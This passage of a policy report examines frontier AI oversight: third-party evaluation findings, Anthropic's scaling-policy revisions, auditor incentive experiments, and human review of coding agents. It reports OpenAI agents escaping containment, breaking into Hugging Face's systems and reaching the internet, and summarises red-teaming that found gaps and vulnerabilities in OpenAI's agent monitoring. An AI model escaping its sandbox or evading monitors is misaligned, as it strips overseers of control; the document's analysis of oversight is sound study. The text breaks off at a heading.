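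More precise wording has a drawback, as Wijen warned about uniform rules in opaque fields. Under Local Law 144, for example, an employer can follow the exact formula for the impact ratio and still give most of its interviews to men. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose strictly requiring laboratories to state their limits, while allowing flexibility in what those limits are. A laboratory that never handles five-person mixtures wouldn't have to test them, but it would have to say so. This resembles Wijen's proposal for a common core with local variants.

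A laboratory could still set itself a very lenient limit, but a defence lawyer in a criminal trial can ask why it was willing to accept a 16% error rate. That is much easier than attacking a statement that the laboratory "considered" the matter. Job applicants have no such chance, because Local Law 144 doesn't let them sue and they may never learn that a tool rejected them. If an AI company could choose its own limits, someone outside the company would need to be able to see and understand them, and have a reason to object.

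## The public record of frontier AI companies' safety processes

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, mostly choose their own limits. Outsiders judge them mainly by published documents, which are a better guide to what the companies promised than to what their staff did.

### What companies did about outsiders' findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies act on the risks that outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, split them into 1,120 findings, and then narrowed these down.

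1. They kept 211 adverse findings that rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.
2. They identified 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance.
3. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and credited the finding.

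No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Judging hazards by the companies' own frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss hazards it has promised to take seriously.

The study's main limitation is that it doesn't count fixes that companies kept private or announced without mentioning the finding. Companies had documented responses to 25 of the 179 problems, so the true response rate is at least 14%, but it could be far higher. If they had quietly fixed half of the other 154, they would have responded to 102, or 57%. Wright and colleagues had the same difficulty with New York employers, where a missing document could have several explanations.

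Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet about a problem. Describing a fix can show attackers where the weakness was, and a company may already have known about the problem or replaced the model. A worse reason is that admitting a fault could help a regulator or someone who wants to sue. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. But an evaluator who can't tell whether a company fixed a problem doesn't know whether to test for it again.

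Governments did little with the findings either. Casper and colleagues documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. Under a simple procedure of this kind in the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board and give reasons for any refusal.

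Published findings are also an uneven sample of the problems that exist. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, and classes 68% of them as internal. Companies hold the data, logs and access that evaluators need. This lets them largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public hears about it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and such tests reveal little about how a company runs its own systems.

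### Anthropic's framework from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar document. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold the model back.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the policy's original purpose as a forcing function. If a company declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, it would hopefully work urgently on those protections. The essay was written after the policy had changed, so it is weaker evidence of the original purpose than a document from 2023 would be.

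Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and twice in 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The biggest revision was version 3.0, in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry and dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for external review. Anthropic released four more versions by July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes that include new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

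These revisions could be corrections to a rule that no longer served its purpose. Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the change, that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. If tests can't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that depends on it may keep staff arguing about definitions when they should be studying the hazard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is on balance better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. On this view, Anthropic avoided policy-practice decoupling by dropping a promise it didn't expect to keep.

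The other interpretation is that Anthropic lowered its standard under pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a critical scorecard from an advocacy group, describes the change as a "walk-back on pause commitments" and asks Anthropic to reverse it. A forcing function works only if missing the target has a serious consequence, and the pause was that consequence. GovAI shares part of this concern, because other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. That fits both interpretations, since a promise that one company can't keep alone may be a bad rule because of the pressure.

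The roadmap partly replaces the old incentive. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. The goal is well designed in that staff had to match a real comparison group, not just hold a certain number of test sessions. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and missing the goal would not have stopped a release.

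### How to distinguish a correction from a lower standard

Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether new safety information or a competitor's move came just before a revision. Such timing can be hard to interpret, as one earlier change shows. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, leaving out some attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A company might make such a change because it was about to miss its target, or because it had never examined the rule closely until it had to apply it, and then found part of it unrealistic.

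The direction of the changes would be more informative. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of recent versions, so researchers could classify each change as stricter, looser or neutral without knowing which model was due for release. Corrections should tighten some rules and loosen others. If nearly all the important changes loosened the rules, and most came shortly before a model would have broken them, pressure would be the better explanation.

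Researchers could also apply the old 2025 policy to later decisions. Suppose Anthropic released five models under the new policy. If the old one would have allowed all five, the revision would have made little practical difference so far. If it would have held back three of them, researchers would next ask what had made those releases safe enough. They would need test results and internal discussions that Anthropic may not have published.

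Anthropic can still pause without the old promise. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the view that Anthropic will release anything it can build. It is weaker evidence about the policy revision, because the old version might have required a pause sooner, and outsiders can't hold a company to a voluntary pause.

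Neither interpretation describes means-ends inversion, in which the company would have kept its thresholds and continued testing models against them even after learning that the results were ambiguous. Lowering a standard under pressure is a different problem, closer to NASA's repeated increases in the O-ring damage it would accept.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then halted development of its models. It did so again in September, after another agent reached the public internet during a training run that was supposed to have no live access. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed this was impossible and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

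OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for further gaps. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

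OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause ended on 1 October and that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Stopping was expensive, but OpenAI did it because an incident had contradicted its written argument. By contrast, after a duct burst on another aircraft, the Nimrod project team finished its safety case without revising it. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume, and public pressure may have affected its decision to stop.

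### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses a monitoring system to watch its internal agents for dangerous behaviour. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, tested the system from inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access as unusually deep. They could read OpenAI's code, the monitors' settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, mainly about how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could in principle interfere with it.

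They found vulnerabilities and a gap in coverage. When the exercise began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, during which a model can act for long periods. Such gaps matter even if the monitor works well elsewhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions in the activity it covers, but covers only 60% of all activity. If dangerous actions are equally common in covered and uncovered activity, it catches 57% of them overall. A company that measured only the 95% would think its monitor caught nearly all dangerous actions.

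OpenAI announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it has since extended the system to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated those claims.

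This is the clearest example in the public record of an outside check that led to a change. The testers directly examined what the monitoring covered, whereas a conventional audit might have confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring policy and followed it. Rein and Kaufman note that the exercise did not assess improvements already under way, so OpenAI might have closed some gaps without the report. A second visit could establish whether the fixes work.

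### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

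The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

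The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can give outsiders deep access only if its staff respect some limits on what they share, so enforcing a confidentiality rule may protect outside evaluation. But on Korbak's account, OpenAI punished the kind of communication the evaluation needed. An independent review could compare the messages with the policy and with how OpenAI treated similar cases. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make outside evaluation harder, because evaluators rely on interviews and other employees may now say less.

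### What the new rules require

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that will soon add to their commitments, and in December they agreed on dates for the new ones. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors the companies hire have no deadline for finishing their work.

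Several states have passed binding laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and undergo annual independent audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York and California also have reporting rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's rules apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

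| Source of the duty | Date | What companies must do | Activity or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 | Form a safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls | Activity |
| White House accord | 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Depends on what the standards require |
| White House accord | 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is complying | Activity |
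| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Activity |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Activity, but the reports contain information about results |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Activity, but the reports contain information about results |

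A company could meet the accord's auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. This may be a reasonable first step, since a company has to hire an auditor before an audit can take place. Requiring results is also difficult, because a law that demanded no catastrophes would appear to work until one happened.

The accord's auditors will also start work before anyone has settled what a good audit is. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, says the only generally recognized American framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST. California has only just asked a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

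One likely standard for an audit is the company's own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. They observed that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies accountable. But companies write their own frameworks and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. An auditor who checked Anthropic against whichever version was current might find full compliance throughout, even if the requirements had become weaker.

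Incident reporting is the most promising of the new duties, because it could supply some of the missing feedback on whether the rules work. It depends on companies noticing incidents and classifying them honestly. A company with poor monitoring will have less to report, so regulators shouldn't treat a low count as evidence of safety. New York City's hiring regulator made a similar mistake when it took the small number of complaints as a sign of compliance.

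### Does this record show inversion?

It is too early to look for the first sign, rising compliance without better outcomes. Companies produce more safety documents than they did in 2023, and several serious incidents occurred in 2026. But the agents also became more capable and companies used them more, so incidents might have been worse without the safeguards. Disclosure also increased. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, or model behaviour that its developers did not intend, and six reports were published at once. To compare one year with the next, researchers would need the number of incidents relative to how much the agents did, with the same definition of an incident each year.

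The second sign is a refusal to make exceptions that would serve a rule's purpose. The dismissals at OpenAI are the only possible example in the public record, and they count only if the researchers' account is correct and sharing the information would have improved safety. Refusals normally happen in meetings and private messages, so their absence from public documents is weak evidence that they don't occur.

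The record contains more evidence on the third sign, a rule that stays in place despite evidence against it, and most of that evidence counts against inversion. OpenAI stopped training when its assumptions failed and extended its monitoring after an outside test. Anthropic replaced thresholds it had found ambiguous. However, these are decisions the companies chose to announce or outsiders happened to see. The 154 findings without a documented response could include cases where a company learned that a safeguard was failing and kept it anyway. Researchers could send each company its unanswered findings, ask what it did about them, and retest a random sample of the problems it says it fixed.

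## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Retesting a sample of the problems that companies say they have fixed would be a back-check, a method economists have tried in a large field experiment. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to change how auditors got work and were paid. They introduced the changes at randomly chosen plants to test whether the changes made auditors more honest.

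### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996 a court-ordered scheme required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

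Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. The regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality, and industry sued to abolish the audits on the ground that the regulator ignored them, but lost. The requirement stayed in place after people had stopped believing in it, which is one sign of means-ends inversion. Here, though, a court order kept it in place, and nobody seems to have been devoted to it.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes over two years:

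1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
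4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of the other plants, where auditors did not expect checks. Of these readings, 56% were within the legal limits. The auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher, so about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For airborne dust, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

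The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where only 14% of back-check readings fell. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme. The difference between plants also suggests that the false reports came from incentives rather than attachment to a routine, because an auditor with ingrained habits would have carried them from one plant to the next.

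About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator penalized plants. It took its most severe actions, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in less than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded more to the likely penalty than to the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system strongly influence the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

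The researchers tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on each other. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without measuring properly. Back-checks would do less if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more business, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped, though that comparison was not randomized.

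In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people double-checking the work might eventually collude with the auditors.

### How checking one reading in five can deter

A 20% rate sounds low, but the risk accumulates for an auditor who falsifies often. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one of *n* false readings gets one is

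1 − 0.8ⁿ

An auditor who falsifies one reading has a 20% chance of having it checked. With five false readings, the chance that at least one is checked is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. Random checks at this rate are therefore much better at catching habitual falsifiers than occasional ones.

The formula is too optimistic if the false readings all come from one visit. A back-checker can measure several pollutants in one trip to a plant, so five false readings from the same visit may carry little more risk of detection than one. Pollution also varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a false reading. An overseer needs a pattern of mismatches, which is why the Gujarat pay formula averaged over several pollutants.

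The penalty for getting caught must also exceed the cost of honest work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than making up the results. An auditor who dropped from the highest pay band to the lowest lost only 17,500 rupees. On these averages, the accuracy bonus alone would not have made honesty worthwhile. Auditors presumably also feared losing future assignments or their certificates, or preferred to do the job properly once the fee covered it.

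### Workplace inspections and village roads

Regulators can also send their own inspectors. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that it had not. Relative to the comparison group, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%) and their injury costs by 26% (8% to 51%). The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put employers out of business.

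The comparison is less secure than the one in Gujarat. The US Department of Labor's CLEAR review, which shares the study's title, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its random inspections, so they matched inspected workplaces to controls on features such as industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that inspections caused at least part of the difference.

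Injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, and a nervous employer might discourage workers from filing them. But serious injuries are hard to hide, and the fall in costs suggests that the inspections prevented some of them. The improvement also appeared in annual figures, so it can't have been limited to the days when an inspector was present, whereas the benefit in American hospitals seems to have been.

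Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes a randomized experiment on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but in some villages officials were told in advance that theirs would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials and work should have cost, and Olken measured missing spending as the gap between that estimate and what the village reported. Telling officials to expect an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average. Officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption changed form.

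In all three places, the outcome could be measured at factory outlets, in injury claims or on the roads themselves, without trusting the paperwork of the people under inspection. A bad finding could also have serious consequences. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants. These two features probably explain why the checks served their purpose, but three successes aren't enough to prove it. The best evidence on the role of consequences comes from within Gujarat, where audits became more accurate generally, but the plants that cleaned up were mainly those that risked severe penalties.

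### Who chooses, pays and rechecks AI evaluators

AI companies mostly engage outside evaluators on terms like those of Gujarat's old system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares this with the credit-rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper proposes instead that licensed expert bodies, called independent verification organizations, assess whether an AI system meets specific requirements.

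| | Gujarat experiment | AI companies in late 2026 | Proposed verification system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Researchers, at random | The company | A fund administrator that companies don't control |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Often the company | A compulsory fund that companies pay into |
| Who rechecks? | Engineering colleges, unannounced | Nobody routinely | An oversight body, which reviews random, high-stakes and disputed cases |
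| What does accuracy earn? | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation, but no formal reward | A better chance of future assignments |

Under the proposal, a company could object to its assigned evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Compulsory fees have a precedent in the United States, where drug companies help pay for the government's review of their products. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but the board still depends on Meta to add money.

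Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

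Many current efforts focus on evaluators' qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord requires outside assessments without defining who is qualified or independent. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from such definitions, but the complaint is fair. Auditors in Gujarat already had to meet technical standards and hold certificates when 29% of their readings were falsely reported as compliant, which suggests that definitions would not be enough.

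The kind of recheck matters as well. A body that reviews an evaluator's files can catch skipped steps and unsupported conclusions, but it may miss that the evaluator carefully tested the wrong version of a model. The Gujarat colleges took new measurements, which is a stronger check. The proposed verification fund comes closer to this with a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

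A 20% recheck rate would also deter less in AI, because an evaluator produces a few large reports, while a pollution auditor produces many small readings. An evaluator who did three careless assessments in a year would have only a 49% chance of having any of them rechecked. Rechecking part of every report would be better. Suppose a report makes 30 factual claims and five of them are wrong. A second team that retests six claims at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the five.

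### What a simulation adds on evaluator capture

Evaluator capture occurs when evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess weakens their judgment. Dave and colleagues added it to their simulated AI market by making the evaluator a business. Companies could pay to submit several versions of a model and publish the best score, and those that paid also got early information about new tests. In two runs where language models made the companies' decisions, published scores moved slightly further from customers' satisfaction than in matching runs without these payments.

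This is weak evidence. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size, and publishing only the best score inflates the reported result, as on Arena. The two simulation methods also disagreed about whether payments made the market more concentrated. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence that an auditor's financial dependence distorts reports, though it comes from a different industry.

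### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies have begun to embed outside evaluators, giving them access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the first case, in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

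The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

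The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers can't be seen from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to be embedded, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

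Critics worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will stop challenging them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

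The Gujarat results bear directly on the last of these objections, because random assignment took away a plant's power to replace its auditor. They are much less informative about friendship, because the auditors spent only about a day at a plant in each of three seasons and had little time to become part of it. Duflo and colleagues thought that longer assignments might be better where an auditor must first learn a complicated business, such as an AI company.

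As a compromise, embedded evaluators could stay long enough to understand the systems, and a separate team that isn't embedded could then recheck some of their findings. Publication rules could help too. Anthropic plans to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but has said it won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, in which the evaluator controls the text and discloses whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. It also lists unannounced assessments as an option, which would be harder for a company to prepare for. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the visit, which is one reason the surprise back-checks were valuable.

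### What doesn't carry over from Gujarat

The supply of evaluators is the most immediate difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Gujarat also had colleges that could do back-checks but never competed with those firms for work. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. If only three teams can do a certain assessment, choosing one at random still sends the same people back to the same company, and a rival or former colleague will do any recheck. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

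Secrecy is another obstacle. A back-checker in Gujarat could take a sample from the outlet pipe, but someone rechecking an AI assessment may need unreleased models, training records and logs that only the company holds. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust, and placed the best existing practice at the lowest. They said the highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, wasn't yet feasible. The proposal for verification organizations would let a neutral body settle disputes over access. It would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

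The deepest problem is that there is no agreed way to measure AI risk. The Gujarat auditors and back-checkers measured dust with the same equipment and compared it with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two competent AI evaluators could look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Paying evaluators to match a second team's findings would then encourage them to use whatever method they expected that team to use. They might come to treat agreement as the goal instead of assessing the risk accurately, which would be a new case of means-ends inversion.

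Back-checks work better for narrower claims. A second team can test whether a vulnerability still works, whether a score can be reproduced, or what share of agents' activity a monitor covers. For some harder questions, overseers could create a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The proposal for verification organizations includes a similar idea from forensic laboratories, mixing test cases into an evaluator's ordinary work. An overseer could, for example, have a company disable part of its monitoring in a safe test environment, and pay evaluators more if they notice. This would show whether they had looked carefully, but an evaluator who found every planted fault could still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

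## Experiments and usage records on people and AI agents as reviewers

Planted faults could also test a much more common kind of evaluator, the person who approves an AI agent's actions. A coding agent, for example, writes and runs software on someone's computer, and may ask permission before each command that could do damage so that a person can judge whether it is safe. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and each one interrupts the work. Refusing a harmless command wastes time, and refusing a harmful one usually earns no credit because nobody sees the damage it would have done. Since approving is nearly always the right answer, it easily becomes a step to complete rather than a judgment about safety.

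### Green's case against human oversight rules

Lawmakers have relied on human approval for years. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on software that helps governments make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Policymakers assumed that people could catch the software's mistakes, but Green concluded that most research contradicted this. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically for the worse, by detaining people whose scores favored release.

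Green also argued that these rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that there is no reason to use a score unless it can change a sentence, and a score that can do that needs to be accurate. Giving judges discretion doesn't make it accurate. When such a system causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the front-line employee who approved the decision, even though senior officials chose the software.

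Some official guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. Green thought this would not solve the problem, because people who overrule software are often wrong. One study, however, found that child-protection staff in Allegheny County had corrected many of their screening tool's errors. The evidence also concerned simpler software than today's agents. Green mainly recommended requiring agencies to show that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it.

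### Confident reviewers who missed the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, the code passed the checks but had a silent fault that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

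Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the fault, but part of that time must have gone into fixing it.

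Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants saw their results in between, which may have made them more careful, but they also had more practice by then. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

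A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Managers who judged the interface by speed and user satisfaction would have thought it improved oversight.

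Reviewers can also check too much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. This might catch many errors, but it leaves little reason to use the AI. Participants preferred to check selectively, for example by concentrating on borderline grades and on the kinds of answers they expected the AI to grade badly.

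### Why a refusal rate doesn't measure detection

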